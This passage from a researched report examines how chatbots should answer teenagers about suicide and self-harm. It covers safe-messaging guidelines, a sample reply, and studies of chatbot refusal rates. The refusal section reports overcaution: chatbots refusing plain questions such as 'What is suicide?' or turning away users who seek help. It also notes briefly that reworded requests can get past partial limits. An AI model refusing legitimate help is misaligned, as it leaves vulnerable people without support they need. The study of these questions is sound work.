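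A chatbot might ask about suicidal thoughts many times, which could have a different effect from a single survey. *Effects of frequent assessments on the severity of suicidal thoughts* describes 83 adolescent and young adult outpatients in China who received questions about suicidal thoughts three times a day, usually for about two weeks. Their suicidal thoughts decreased over that time, though not equally for everyone. The study had no comparison group, so the patients might have improved anyway. In interviews for *Qualitative content analysis of reactivity effects and feasibility of ecological momentary assessments*, some people at particularly high risk said that repeated questions had intensified or started suicidal thoughts. These thoughts faded within hours, and nobody reported that the questions had led to planning or suicidal behaviour. Being asked seems safe for most people, but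 a chatbot that asks repeatedly should detect when its questions are upsetting someone.

### Stories of coping

Stories about surviving a suicidal crisis might help prevent suicide. Researchers call this the Papageno effect, after a character in Mozart's *The Magic Flute* who considers suicide until three boys remind him of another way out. Niederkrotenthaler, Voracek and colleagues (2010) introduced the name in *Role of media reports in completed and prevented suicide*. They analysed 497 items in the Austrian press and found that suicides decreased slightly after items about people who had coped with suicidal thoughts without acting on them. Like research on the Werther effect, the study could not establish that the stories caused the change.

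Randomized trials have since provided better evidence. *Effects of media stories of hope and recovery on suicidal ideation* (Niederkrotenthaler, Till and colleagues, 2022) combined data from six trials in which some participants read or watched a personal story of recovery and others received material unrelated to suicide. Among 569 people with some vulnerability to suicide, those who received the story had suicidal ideation 0.22 standard deviations lower than those who did not (95% confidence interval 0.04 to 0.39). The average person in the story group would therefore have less suicidal ideation than about 59% of the comparison group.

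The trials followed people for at most four weeks and measured suicidal thoughts rather than attempts. They did not show that the stories made people more willing to seek help, so an encouraging reply may not by itself lead a teenager to seek help from an adult. But the trials do suggest that a careful account of recovery can be safe for vulnerable people.

The same programme may help some viewers and harm others. Romer describes his team's survey about the second season of *13 Reasons Why*. Some of the more vulnerable viewers who watched the whole season were less suicidal afterwards than people who had not watched it, while vulnerable viewers who stopped partway did worse. They may have stopped because they were already feeling worse, so finishing the season might not have helped them.

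### Whether mental health lessons can make pupils feel worse

A newer concern is that teaching children to notice and manage distress may make some of them feel worse. In MYRIAD, a British trial of mindfulness lessons in schools, pupils already at high risk of mental health problems reported more symptoms of depression and lower wellbeing than similar pupils who did not take the lessons.

WISE Teens, an Australian programme, taught whole classes skills from dialectical behaviour therapy over eight sessions. *Investigating the efficacy of a dialectical behaviour therapy-based universal intervention* (Harvey, White and colleagues, 2023) compared 563 pupils who took it with 508 who had their usual classes. The average age was about 13 and a half. Straight after the programme, symptoms of depression were 0.22 standard deviations worse than in the comparison group, and symptoms of anxiety were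 0.28 worse. According to PsyPost's *Study highlights potential adverse effects of universal school-based mental health programs*, depression worsened significantly in 13% of pupils who took the programme and 7% of the others.

Six months later most of the differences had faded, but the WISE Teens pupils still reported slightly poorer relationships with their parents. The researchers had not assigned pupils at random, so the groups may have differed in other ways. Pupils who practised the skills more at home generally did better, perhaps because practice helped or because pupils who were doing well found it easier to practise.

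Teaching children about mental health might also change how they describe themselves. In 2023, Lucy Foulkes and Jack Andrews, psychologists at Oxford, proposed the "prevalence inflation hypothesis", which holds that awareness campaigns may contribute to the rise in reported mental health problems. *Clarifying the evidence and our position on universal school-based mental health interventions* (Andrews and Foulkes, 2026) restates the two ways this might happen. People may recognise real symptoms they would otherwise not have reported, which is a benefit, or they may start to see mild, ordinary distress as a symptom of a disorder. Both would look like an increase in illness in a survey.

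Important parts of the hypothesis remain untested, and some evidence goes against it. *Is the self-reporting of mental health problems sensitive to public stigma* compared regions of England between 2009 and 2019 and found no evidence that falling stigma explained the rise in self-reported mental disorders. Because the study was about adults and stigma, it does not directly test whether lessons change how teenagers interpret their feelings.

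Chris Bonell and colleagues defend school programmes, arguing that even a small average benefit can matter if it reaches every pupil, and that young people generally find the lessons acceptable. Andrews and Foulkes reply that the average long-term benefits (0.07 standard deviations for depression and 0.09 for anxiety, with confidence intervals that include zero) are too uncertain to support that argument. They also object that Bonell and colleagues overstate their position. Andrews and Foulkes question lessons based on therapies, not every kind of school programme, and say only that such lessons may do harm.

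The two sides agree that some trials have reported bad outcomes. One review looked at group programmes based on mindfulness or cognitive behavioural therapy (a talking treatment that works on habits of thought). It found that 9% of programmes reported at least one negative effect, as did 33% of the high-quality studies. The 33% is a share of studies, not of pupils. A trial that measures many outcomes may find one negative result by chance, and it is often unclear whether pupils felt worse or had learned to report their feelings differently.

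A short answer to a question could also lead to over-interpretation, although it is a much smaller intervention than eight lessons and goes to someone who asked. Suppose a boy who has felt low for a week since a break-up asks a chatbot if he has depression. A list of symptoms might persuade him that he does. A better answer would explain that sadness after a loss is common, ask how long it has lasted and whether he can still sleep and go to school, and tell him when to see a doctor.

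### From mass media to a private answer

A newspaper report about suicide reaches many people who were not thinking about the subject. A teenager who asks a chatbot about suicide already is, so an answer cannot introduce the topic to her. Gould's trial further weakens the worry about planting the idea, since raising the subject did no detectable harm even to students who had not brought it up. But the researchers asked those students questions and did not give them information about suicide. The trial therefore supports a chatbot asking a teenager whether she is having suicidal thoughts more directly than it supports any particular answer to her questions.

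People who ask are also likely to be more vulnerable than the average newspaper reader. The 13% rise after celebrity suicides is an average over whole populations, in which most people were probably never at risk. A harmful message sent only to people who ask about suicide could therefore do more damage per reader. These people may also benefit more from a good answer, since recovery stories helped vulnerable participants in trials. Research on news coverage doesn't show which effect would be larger. Niederkrotenthaler and colleagues excluded studies of online searches about suicide from their 2020 review because those studies could not distinguish people looking for help from people looking for websites that encourage suicide.

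A factual answer, such as a description of depression, usually gives the reader nobody to identify with, so identification, one of the likelier routes of contagion, is mostly absent. Identification can still happen if a teenager asks about a singer's death and the chatbot tells the story in moving detail, or if a companion chatbot plays a character who talks about wanting to die. Normalisation is harder to rule out, but the wording can reduce it, for example by saying "other people have felt this too, and many of them found help" instead of "many people do this".

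Unlike an article, a chatbot can also ask what the teenager meant and change its answer. If she says that a reply has made her feel worse, it can stop and help her contact someone. But her follow-up questions may also lead from a general question to details that an article would have left out. She can also come back every night. Most of the trials on asking about suicide tested a survey or an interview, so they provide little evidence about the effect of months of conversation about wanting to die.

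Details of suicide methods are just as dangerous in a private conversation as in the news, because someone considering suicide can use them from either source. A person who asks for them is also more likely to be considering suicide than someone who reads them in a newspaper, and a chatbot that answers follow-up questions could fill gaps that a news report leaves. It would be unethical to measure this risk by giving such details to suicidal teenagers in a trial, so the 30% rise in suicides by a publicised method is probably about the best evidence we will get. It is a strong reason to withhold methods from a minor, however she words the request, but not a reason to withhold an explanation of what suicidal thoughts are or how people recover from them.

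## Safe-messaging rules and how they apply to a conversation

Safe messaging is a set of rules for talking about suicide and self-harm in ways that lower the risk of imitation and encourage people to seek help. It grew out of journalists' efforts to write about suicide without spreading methods. The best-known rules are for journalists or for young people posting on social media, so some need changing before a chatbot can use them in a conversation with one teenager.

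### Who wrote the rules

The World Health Organization's *Preventing suicide* (2023) is the fourth edition of a guide for journalists first published in 2000. It draws on more than 100 studies of media coverage, most of them from high-income countries, and dozens of outside experts reviewed it. One of the two specialists who led the revision, Thomas Niederkrotenthaler, also led the 2020 review of suicides after news coverage, so some of the guide's main evidence comes from a person who helped revise it.

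The Samaritans, a British charity that runs a helpline, first issued guidelines for the press about 30 years ago, according to HoldtheFrontPage, a news site for journalists. The current edition, *Media Guidelines for Reporting Suicide* (2026), draws on international research and consultation with journalists, academics and people who have experienced suicidal thoughts or bereavement. The Samaritans say they want to support safe public discussion of suicide, "not to shut down conversations about it".

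Orygen, an Australian centre for youth mental health, produces the #chatsafe guidelines for young people who talk about suicide online. The first version came out in 2018, and a 2023 revision added guidance on self-harm. The guidelines are the closest of the three to what a chatbot needs because they include advice on replying to a particular person who may be suicidal.

### How a Delphi panel works

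Orygen's researchers developed the #chatsafe guidelines using the Delphi method, in which experts rate statements in rounds until they agree on a set. *The #chatsafe project. Developing guidelines to help young people communicate safely* (Robinson, Hill and colleagues, 2018) describes the process, which began with 284 pieces of advice taken from 73 articles, websites and reports. Two panels, one of 43 researchers and media specialists and one of 27 young people aged 18 to 25, rated each piece of advice on a five-point scale from "essential" to "should not be included".

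A statement went into the guidelines if at least 80% of each panel rated it essential or important. Statements that fell just short went to a second round, along with new suggestions from the panels. Before voting again, members saw how their ratings compared with everyone else's. The panels accepted 171 of 305 statements. *#chatsafe 2.0. updated guidelines to support young people to communicate safely online* (Robinson, Thorn and colleagues, 2023) describes the revision, for which 29 professionals and 74 young people were recruited and accepted 191 of 454 statements.

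A Delphi study can show that a panel agrees on advice, but not that the advice works. The method is useful where trials are difficult or unethical. Panel members who see the group's votes may also move towards the majority. In the 2023 study, only 58% of the young people completed both rounds, and those who disagreed most may have been more likely to drop out. The guidelines are for people aged 12 to 25, according to *Can #chatsafe support parents and carers beyond Australia?*, but the youth panel's members were 17 to 25, with an average age of 21. However, 82% of them had experience of self-harm or suicide.

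Advice that the panels rejected is not necessarily dangerous. In 2018 the young people wanted a rule that anyone worried about a post should always contact its author directly. The rule failed because the professionals feared that teenagers would take on too much responsibility. The 2018 guidelines did include sample wording for asking a friend about suicide, but in 2023 both panels declined to recommend asking directly. Robinson and colleagues still added an explanation that asking is not unsafe, and made clear that the panels had not endorsed it. I would give that vote little weight for a chatbot, because the panels were deciding what to expect of a worried friend, whereas Gould's school trial tested the effect of asking about suicide and found no detectable harm.

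### The rules and the reasons for them

The three sets overlap heavily. Their main rules are these:

- Leave out the method and the place. Someone already considering suicide may copy either one. The World Health Organization adds that vulnerable readers can recall pictures of a suicidal act much later, during a crisis of their own.
- Do not give a single cause. Suicide has many causes acting together, and a reader going through the same break-up may identify with someone who supposedly died because of one.
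- Do not make suicide seem heroic, romantic or a solution. Glorifying a death can suggest that society honours it. The Samaritans also advise against presenting suicide as an understandable response to hardship, because this makes it seem normal.
- Use plain wording. "Died by suicide" is better than "committed suicide", which suggests a crime, and "successful" implies that death was a good outcome. Stigma of this kind discourages people from seeking help.
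- Describe coping and recovery. People in similar trouble may copy what helped. The person in the story should not seem miraculous, or readers in crisis may feel that recovery is out of their reach.
- Give a route to help. One or two services are enough, since a reader faced with a long list may not know which to try.

The guidelines differ on content warnings. The Samaritans say a warning at the start of an article can help vulnerable people decide whether to read it. The #chatsafe panels did not endorse warnings in 2023. Robinson and colleagues cite a meta-analysis, not specific to suicide, which found that warnings did not deter people from viewing sensitive material or make it less upsetting.

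### Whether following the rules works

The best-known evidence comes from Vienna, where suicides in one public setting rose sharply from 1984. In mid-1987 suicide-prevention specialists wrote press guidelines and began talks with newspapers, which eventually agreed to stop reporting these cases. Suicides in that setting fell by 75% in the second half of the year and stayed low for five years, according to Sonneck, Etzersdorfer and Nagel-Kuess (1994).

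This was a before-and-after comparison with no control city. A sudden peak often subsides without any intervention, although that would not easily explain five years of lower numbers. Something else in Vienna might also have changed in 1987. Arendt, Markiewitz and Scherr point out in *News for life* that the original researchers never systematically analysed the newspapers, so the claim that reporting improved is based on their own impressions.

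Two other findings make the Vienna result more convincing. The World Health Organization reports that the city's overall suicide rate fell by 20%, which suggests that suicides did not simply move elsewhere. Austria's national rate also fell after the guidelines were distributed repeatedly, most clearly in regions where newspapers cooperated closely. This regional difference is the closest evidence to a controlled comparison, though it doesn't come from an experiment.

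The results in Vienna do not imply that a chatbot should refuse to discuss suicide. Newspapers there largely stopped running stories about suicide deaths, but they were not refusing to answer anyone's question, so the results cannot show what happens when a chatbot does.

A more recent German study tried to improve coverage of suicide rather than stop it. In 2019, Arendt and colleagues offered online training to 63 newsrooms, and 22 took part. The researchers analysed 4,015 articles about suicide from before, during and after the training. About half named a method or place, and only 3% described someone overcoming a suicidal crisis. Reporting improved, and there was tentative evidence of fewer suicides. Because the newsrooms had volunteered, the study could not establish that the training caused either change.

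Evaluations of #chatsafe have measured how young people communicate, not whether they harm themselves. *Can a social media intervention improve online communication about suicide?* (La Sala, Teh and colleagues, 2021) reports a study in which participants aged 16 to 25 received one post a week for 12 weeks. Among the 189 who completed all the surveys, the median score for perceived ability to help a suicidal person rose from 74 to 81, on a scale from 20 to 100. Among those who had posted about suicide, the share who checked their posts for unsafe content rose from 49% to 82%. There were no serious adverse events, but about a fifth said the campaign had affected them negatively, most of them answering "somewhat".

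La Sala, Pirkis and colleagues (2023), in *Acceptability and Potential Impact of the #chatsafe Suicide Postvention Response*, found similar gains among 266 young people who knew of a recent suicide or attempt. Neither study had a control group, and many participants dropped out of both. A randomized trial with 400 participants should provide better evidence on confidence and safe communication, the outcomes named in its protocol, *Testing the Impact of the #chatsafe Intervention on Young People's Ability*. The trial's results were still unpublished when *The #chatsafe Youth Participation Model* appeared.

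None of these studies tested one rule at a time. The rule against naming methods has the strongest separate support, because suicides by a particular method have risen after it was publicised. Much less is known about whether a phrase such as "died by suicide" changes what anyone does.

### From an article to a private reply

The rule against naming methods and places applies unchanged to a chatbot, but must cover the whole conversation. Arif, Borah and Mihalcea (2026), in *The Age of Curiosity Meets the Age of AI*, note that language models can give out harmful information piece by piece. If a teenager names a method, the chatbot does not need to repeat it, comment on how dangerous it is or compare it with another. The #chatsafe advice against comparing scars or injuries also applies.

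The rule against presenting suicide as romantic or heroic also applies in conversation, and it matters most for companion chatbots, whose characters may be written to be dramatic. The rule about plain wording applies too, but if a boy writes that his cousin "committed suicide", correcting him would be unkind. The chatbot can say "died by suicide" in its own reply.

The rule against single-cause explanations needs more care. A journalist can leave out such an explanation, but a teenager may offer one herself, for instance by saying she wants to die because her boyfriend left. Telling her that suicide is complex would sound like a lecture. It would be better to take the break-up seriously and ask what else has been going on, without confirming that the break-up alone explains how she feels.

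Recovery stories are harder for a chatbot to offer than for a newspaper. A journalist can interview someone who survived a crisis, but a chatbot has no such experience and should not invent a survivor. It can truthfully say that people recover, or direct the minor to a published account that follows safe-messaging rules. The trials of recovery stories used personal accounts, so a general statement that people recover may do less good. An uplifting story in reply to a first disclosure could also feel like changing the subject.

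The World Health Organization advises journalists to state facts without repeating myths, because readers tend to remember the myth. But a teenager who asks whether people who talk about suicide are only seeking attention has already stated the myth, so the chatbot has to answer it. It can start by saying that talk of suicide always deserves to be taken seriously. The Samaritans urge caution in giving children statistics, since alarming numbers can make suicide seem more common than it is. The same caution seems sensible for statistics on self-harm.

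A newspaper article lists the same support services for every reader, preferably near the top. A chatbot can do better by choosing a service that suits the user's country and age. But a phone number at the top of a private reply may look like an attempt to get rid of the user, so it usually belongs after the answer, unless the user is in immediate danger.

In a private conversation, the equivalent of rules about front pages, headlines and repeated coverage is to avoid raising the subject needlessly. The Samaritans ask editors to think carefully before promoting suicide stories through push notifications. A chatbot that remembers past conversations could create a similar problem by bringing up self-harm when a girl who discussed it the day before returns for help with chemistry. If she had described an immediate danger, though, checking on her would be right.

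### What the rules leave out

Journalists cannot ask each reader whether she is safe, so their guidelines don't cover how to ask or how to respond to the answer. Someone who has thought about suicide but has no intention of acting needs a different reply from someone who may act tonight. The guidelines also don't cover what to do when a teenager ignores the question or says she is fine in a way that suggests she isn't.

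The guidelines also don't cover how to respond when a user asks for help writing a suicide note, since they only tell journalists not to publish the details of such notes. A chatbot should decline and treat the request as a disclosure of risk, by asking about the user's safety and helping them reach someone for support.

In the first round of voting in 2023, the young people on the #chatsafe panel strongly supported posting first-aid advice for self-harm injuries, but the professionals did not. Their reluctance makes sense for a public post, which might make self-harm seem safer, but less sense for a conversation with a girl who has just said she is hurt. She needs to know when to get medical care, and a chatbot can tell her without discussing how the injury happened.

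Earlier messages can also change what counts as good advice. If a girl wrote last week that her stepfather hits her, a system without access to that message might tell her to talk to him. Memory can therefore make advice safer, though lawyers in the California cases object to ChatGPT storing intimate details. A chatbot can remember a danger at home without acting like a close friend.

### A reply to the 15-year-old

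The girl who says that hurting herself makes her feel better, and asks if that is normal, could receive something like this:

> That's hard to ask, and I'm glad you did. Other people have felt relief after hurting themselves too, and it doesn't make you a bad or strange person. The relief usually fades, though, and whatever was upsetting you is still there, so it's worth getting help even if this doesn't feel serious. With support, people find other ways to cope. A good first step is to tell an adult you feel safe with, maybe a relative, a teacher or a school nurse, and I can help you work out what to say. You can also contact [a helpline for young people in her country]. If you're badly hurt, or you might act on thoughts of ending your life, call [the emergency number] or go to a safe adult near you now. Are you hurt at the moment, and have you had any thoughts of suicide?

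The opening sentence gives her credit for asking, since shame keeps many young people from telling anyone. It does not describe the chatbot as worried or heartbroken, because that would be feigning emotion and might encourage her to look after the chatbot.

"Other people have felt relief" answers her question. It gives no percentage and avoids "lots of people", so it reassures her without making self-harm sound like an ordinary habit. In a leaflet for a whole school, mentioning relief could give some pupils a reason to try self-harm. But she already knows about the relief, and denying it would make the rest of the reply less believable.

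The sentence about relief fading keeps the reassurance from sounding like approval. "Whatever was upsetting you" leaves room for several causes, or for one she can't yet name. "Even if it doesn't feel serious" is there because young people often put off seeking help when they are unsure whether their problem is serious enough to need it. The sentence about other ways to cope gives the recovery message without making up a survivor's story.

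The reply suggests "an adult you feel safe with" because her parents may be part of the problem. Arif and colleagues tested models on questions from younger children, aged 7 to 11. When a parent or relative might be causing the harm, 16 of 65 replies recommended a parent or family member without qualification. The reply also offers to help with wording, which gives her an easier next step than starting the conversation with an adult on her own. If she had mentioned violence at home, the chatbot would need to drop "a relative" or ask which relatives are safe.

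The reply names one helpline, following the World Health Organization's advice to keep the list short. The emergency sentence comes before the questions because she may close the window without answering them. For the same reason, the reply contains more than a first message ideally would. If she were certain to stay, the first message might answer her question and ask about safety, leaving the helpline for the next message.

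The reply ends with the safety questions so she can see what to answer. The questions use the word "suicide" because a vague question such as "are you having dark thoughts?" is easy to misunderstand. If she says no to both, the conversation can turn to whom she might tell and how to begin. If she says she has had thoughts of suicide, the chatbot should stop giving general information about self-harm, ask whether she thinks she might act on those thoughts now, and focus on getting her in touch with a person.

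## What refusal and deflection cost

Many chatbots have answered messages about suicide and self-harm with a line of sympathy and advice to talk to somebody else. Sometimes that is the right response, but its drawbacks are harder to see than those of a bad answer, because a person who gets nothing useful may just close the window.

### How a refusal comes about

The crudest way to produce a refusal is to send a stock reply whenever a message contains a word from a forbidden list. A filter for the word "suicide" cannot distinguish a request for a method from a boy asking what to say to his cousins after their father died by suicide. Web filters in schools and libraries had the same weakness long before chatbots, and a filter meant to block pornography could also block a page about breast cancer.

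A classifier, a program trained to estimate how likely a message is to be dangerous, does better because it can take the whole sentence into account. The user gets the stock reply if the estimate passes a cut-off, which someone has to choose. A lower cut-off stops more dangerous messages but also more harmless ones.

A model may also refuse with no filter in place. Developers train models to decline harmful requests, and this training can lead them to decline messages that only resemble such requests. Goel, Shimgekar and colleagues (2026), in *Risk and Refusal*, found signs of this in the two models that refused most often of the eight they tested. Without using examples about suicide, they identified a pattern of internal activity that separates ordinary harmful requests from harmless ones. The same pattern predicted which posts about suicidal thoughts or self-harm the models would refuse.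 When one refused post was compared with one answered post, the pattern correctly identified the refused one between 73% and 93% of the time, depending on the model and the set of posts. Refusals fell sharply when the researchers suppressed the pattern, so it is probably part of the cause. They caution that this does not prove the models misclassify pleas for help as harmful requests.

Changing one word in a question can turn a detailed answer into a refusal. In *The Goldilocks Zone*, Van Meter, Wheaton and colleagues (2025) asked ChatGPT how someone feeling depressed could change their thinking to feel more positive, and it gave a detailed plan based on proven treatments. When they changed "depressed" to "suicidal", it replied that it was not equipped to help and told the user to talk to a professional, a friend or a relative. Yet it gave full advice when they asked how best to help a suicidal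 person, so it could produce the information but withheld it from the person who most needed it.

### How often chatbots turn people away

The experiments on exaggerated safety that Röttger and colleagues published in 2024 are now mainly of historical interest. According to Zuromski and colleagues, chatbots at that time refused questions as plain as "What is suicide?"

Van Meter and colleagues tested five AI tools between February and May 2024. They entered ten search queries into each tool three times. Some of the queries came from people who were later hospitalised for suicidal thoughts or behaviour. Of the 150 replies, 79% were supportive in tone, but only 24% included a crisis number. ChatGPT 3.5, GPT-4 and a version of GPT-4 set up to protect patients' health data never provided one. Six replies (4%) included anything from proven suicide-prevention treatments, such as making a safety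 plan, which lists a person's warning signs, ways of coping and people to contact.

Zuromski and colleagues cite the 4% as a possible sign of too much caution. However, six of the ten queries were about methods, and the tools were right to withhold that information. They could still have offered a safety plan or asked what was wrong, but only 17 of the 150 replies asked the user anything. When asked about a method, one tool said it was sorry the user was in pain and recommended medical attention.

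A larger study, by McBain and colleagues in *Psychiatric Services* (2025), tested whether chatbots become more careful as questions become more dangerous. Thirteen psychiatrists and psychologists rated 30 questions from 1 (very low risk) to 5 (very high risk), based on how likely someone was to use the answer to enable suicide. This is different from how much danger the person asking is in. They rated questions about general statistics low, requests for instructions very high, and a request for advice from someone who says she is having suicidal thoughts in the middle.

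Researchers asked ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini each question 100 times in October 2024 and got 9,000 replies, according to 404 Media. No chatbot answered any very-high-risk question. Below that level, clinicians' risk ratings made little difference to whether a question was answered. ChatGPT answered 78% of high-risk questions and 73% of low-risk ones, according to Psychiatric News' *Chatbots Offer Inconsistent Answers to Suicide-Related Queries* (2025). Claude's odds of answering were twice ChatGPT's, and Gemini's were about one-eleventh of ChatGPT's, according to HealthDay.

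The researchers were worried that ChatGPT and Claude answered some questions about which suicide methods are most lethal. Gemini erred the other way, tending not to answer questions about suicide at any level of risk and refusing to name the US state with the highest suicide rate. McBain said Google might have "gone overboard", according to O'Brien and Ortutay's *Parents suing OpenAI and Sam Altman allege ChatGPT coached their 16-year-old* (2025).

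PsyPost lists some limits of the study. The panel of clinicians was small, other experts might have graded the questions differently, and some refusals may have been reactions to a particular word. The researchers recorded only whether a chatbot answered, so a direct reply could still have been poor.

By March 2026, Gemini was answering basic questions about suicide. In *Suicide-Related Responses From AI Chatbots Through Application Programming Interfaces and Consumer-Facing Apps*, Cantor, Huang and colleagues (2026) put the same 30 questions to five chatbots. Gemini's app named the state with the highest suicide rate in 98 of 100 attempts, and all five apps answered every time the user was worried about a suicidal friend. Answers to that question had already been improving. In *An Examination of Generative AI Response to Suicide Inquires*, Campbell, Babb and colleagues (2025) found that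 they were fuller and more accurate in 2024 than in 2023.

Grok's app was the exception. It gave no direct answers in 100 attempts when the user reported suicidal thoughts and asked for advice, and none in another 100 when the user asked what to recommend to someone having such thoughts. Cantor and colleagues counted a reply as a non-answer if it declined to help and only pointed to a crisis service, so some of these replies may have included such a referral. But the same app answered one high-risk question about lethality in 78 of 100 attempts, so a system that is too strict with people seeking help can evidently still give out dangerous information too readily.

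The researchers also tested each chatbot through its API, which outside developers use to build their own products and which lacks many of the app's safeguards. Grok answered both requests for advice every time through the API, so the refusals came from something added around the model. Across all five chatbots, the apps answered 24% of questions about lethality, compared with 48% through the API. That is a real gain in safety, but the apps also answered fewer of the four questions that simply asked for advice or resources. The rate was 86% in the apps and nearly 100% through the API. Grok accounted for almost nine-tenths of that drop. The other four apps lost very little, which shows that stricter protection against dangerous detail does not have to mean turning away people who want help.

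Other evidence also suggests that outright refusal is now concentrated in a few systems. Goel and colleagues gave eight models thousands of social media posts about suicidal thoughts and self-harm. One small model, Phi-4-mini, refused or deflected 21% to 28% of them, depending on their source. Llama-3.1-8B did so for 9% to 19% and GPT-4o-mini for 3% to 7%, while the other five almost never did. But models that engaged with a post did not always reply well. On the posts from Reddit, an automated grader flagged at least one fault in 18% to 64% of replies, depending on the model. The most common fault was not paying attention to what the person had disclosed.

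### What being turned away may do

People who worry about refusals often say that a refusal makes a teenager feel ashamed, so they confide less the next time and turn to a worse source. Researchers have some evidence from adults about the shame, but almost none about the other two effects.

Tang, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Single Turn*, surveyed 32 adults who used chatbots for mental health support and interviewed six users. Of the 32, 13 had been refused while seeking that support. One woman said she felt ashamed when the system told her she was raising something inappropriate. A man mentioned that alcohol tired him more as he got older, and the chatbot told him to see a doctor. He no longer felt supported and began to wonder what the system would do with the information he had shared.

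A third user became angry and sad when ChatGPT told him to seek help, but later decided it had been right. He lived ten minutes from a hospital and a crisis centre. The woman who had felt shame was afraid to call a crisis line because the call might bring the police to her home. A referral may be of little use to a 14-year-old with no transport and no private place to make a call.

The survey was less negative than the interviews. Users and mental health professionals rated examples of refusals on a seven-point scale from extremely harmful to extremely helpful. Users averaged 3.6 and professionals 4.1, both close to the neutral midpoint of 4. Most of the examples came from online complaints, which probably lowered the scores. Participants also expected the long-term effects to be better than the immediate ones. Refusals seem to hurt some people a good deal, but these results don't show that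 they harm the average user.

The wording of a refusal may matter. *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026) compares refusals across subjects and finds that those about suicide and self-harm are the most empathetic and apologetic, but still more judgmental than clinical guidance recommends. Tang's interviewees preferred refusals that put the fault on the system, such as one saying that the chatbot is still learning how to talk about the subject. A teenager might take that better than being told her message breaks the rules.

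The effect on someone already in despair could be worse. A professional whom Tang and colleagues interviewed expected a hopeless person to conclude that "even the AI doesn't want to help me". *PsychoSafe* (2026) warns that a badly judged refusal could deepen distress or give false reassurance. These are informed predictions, and nobody has measured how often these effects occur.

No one has tested whether a refusal makes a young person less likely to confide again. The idea fits Gulliver and colleagues' findings that shame kept many young people from seeking help from other people and that good past experiences encouraged them to seek it. But a teenager may not react to a chatbot as she would to a school counsellor, and might just try another chatbot.

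It is also an inference that she would turn to worse sources, though there is evidence about what she might find. According to Van Meter and colleagues, most people admitted to hospital for suicidal thoughts or behaviour had searched online about mental health in the preceding weeks. In an earlier study of search engines, they found that searches on the subject often returned harmful links if they did not include the word "suicide". In the 2024 test, all eight harmful replies came from Copilot, the tool attached to a search engine, and they were harmful mostly because of the links it supplied. A girl turned away by a chatbot could easily read such pages.

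Being turned away might also lead her to tell her aunt. Companies could test this on low-risk questions by giving some users a short answer and a helpline, giving others only the helpline, and surveying both groups a few days later about whom they had talked to. Testing this on people in immediate danger would be unethical, but there is little reason not to test it on someone who asks what depression is.

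### The case for refusing

A system can't answer safely unless it recognises what kind of message it has received, and systems often don't. Zuromski and colleagues cite a study in which chatbots responded inappropriately at least 20% of the time to messages that only hinted at suicidal intent. In older tests covered by the review *The Application and Ethical Implication of Generative AI in Mental Health*, models correctly flagged only 56.6% of self-harm messages, even when the crisis was explicit. According to *Are artificial intelligence chatbots safe for suicide risk assessment?*, 48% of the chatbot apps in one test failed entirely to direct suicidal users to emergency services, and a fixed rule that sent a crisis number at every mention of suicide would have done better than those apps.

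In another study that Zuromski and colleagues describe, chatbots gave high ratings to warm, validating replies that suicide specialists considered inappropriate. OpenAI has also said that its safeguards can become less reliable as a conversation goes on.

Mistakes on this subject can kill. Even a chatbot that gives a dangerous answer only once in 100,000 conversations would give one to about ten of every million teenagers who asked. Nagata and colleagues cite a survey of 3,466 American adolescents in which 14.7% said a chatbot had encouraged them to harm themselves, with higher rates among the younger ones. We can't tell from the survey what the chatbots wrote, and some teenagers may have taken a clumsy reply as encouragement, but even if most of them did, the rest would be far too many.

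People can also sometimes get around partial limits by rewording a request that the system first refused. A system that never discusses suicide reveals fewer details by mistake.

Experimental evidence also suggests that making a model less likely to refuse can make its replies worse. When Goel and colleagues suppressed refusals in two models responding to Reddit posts, the share of replies with at least one flagged fault rose from 45% to 71% in one and from 48% to 72% in the other. Telling models that a post expressed suicidal thoughts also reduced refusals in those that refused most, but it increased faults in four of the eight models tested. Some replies recommended irrelevant services or escalated the situation unnecessarily. For those four models, a short refusal with a working crisis number might well have been safer.

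Finally, a chatbot can do little about what it learns. Ateev Mehrotra, a doctor and one of McBain's co-authors, told O'Brien and Ortutay that he has a duty to intervene when a patient is at high risk, if necessary by having the patient held against their will. A chatbot has no such duty. Mehrotra still objected to chatbots that give the person a hotline number and leave the problem to them, and to rules that forbid any answer containing the word "suicide", though one could argue that a chatbot should not invite confidences it cannot act on.

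Not all of these arguments support refusing to discuss the whole subject. A system can only refuse a subject it recognises, so an indirect message that misleads a system that answers will often get past one that refuses. A blanket ban therefore most affects teenagers who ask plainly.

Better instructions may also make answering much less dangerous. When Goel and colleagues gave the models guidance written with clinicians, along with labels describing each post, the grader found faults in only 2% to 3% of replies to the Reddit posts. The models that had refused most often also began to refuse less. The same research team prepared the guidance and adapted the grading scheme, so part of the improvement may come from replies matching the grading criteria. The posts were also single messages, and a long conversation would be harder.

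The case for refusing is therefore strongest for products whose makers have not done this work. Cantor and colleagues give the example of a child who tells a video game character that she is thinking of suicide, when the game's developer has built on someone else's model without adding a crisis plan. A plain refusal with a helpline may be the best such a product can safely offer, but a large company with clinicians on call has less excuse for offering only that.

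### A threshold for answering

Whether to answer a question can be written as a comparison. Let *p* be the chance that an answer leads to serious harm, *s* the chance that silence does, and *H* the size of that harm. Let *q* be the chance that an answer helps, and *B* the size of the help. Answering is better when

*p* × *H* < *q* × *B* + *s* × *H*

The left side is the expected harm from answering. The right side is the expected loss from not answering, which combines the help the person misses with any harm that follows from turning her away.

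The figures below are invented to show how the comparison works. The benefit of a clear, useful answer counts as 1, and a death or serious injury counts as 10,000. For now, *s* is zero, on the assumption that silence never does harm, which is deliberately favourable to refusal.

| Invented figures | "What is depression?" | A request for method detail |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Chance that an answer leads to serious harm (*p*) | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
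| Expected harm from answering (*p* × 10,000) | 0.01 | 10 |
| Chance that an answer helps (*q*) | 1 in 5 | 1 in 100 |
| Expected benefit lost by silence (*q* × 1) | 0.2 | 0.01 |

Leaving the factual question unanswered does 20 times as much harm as answering it, so the system should answer unless it expects serious harm to more than one asker in 50,000. Answering the request for method detail does 1,000 times as much harm as not answering. The system should withhold that detail even if the estimated danger is 100 times too high.

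"Silence" in the last column means only leaving out the method. The system can still ask whether the person is safe and help her reach someone, and both would easily pass the test. The comparison is best applied to each piece of information separately, because a single verdict on the whole conversation would exclude the help along with the dangerous information.

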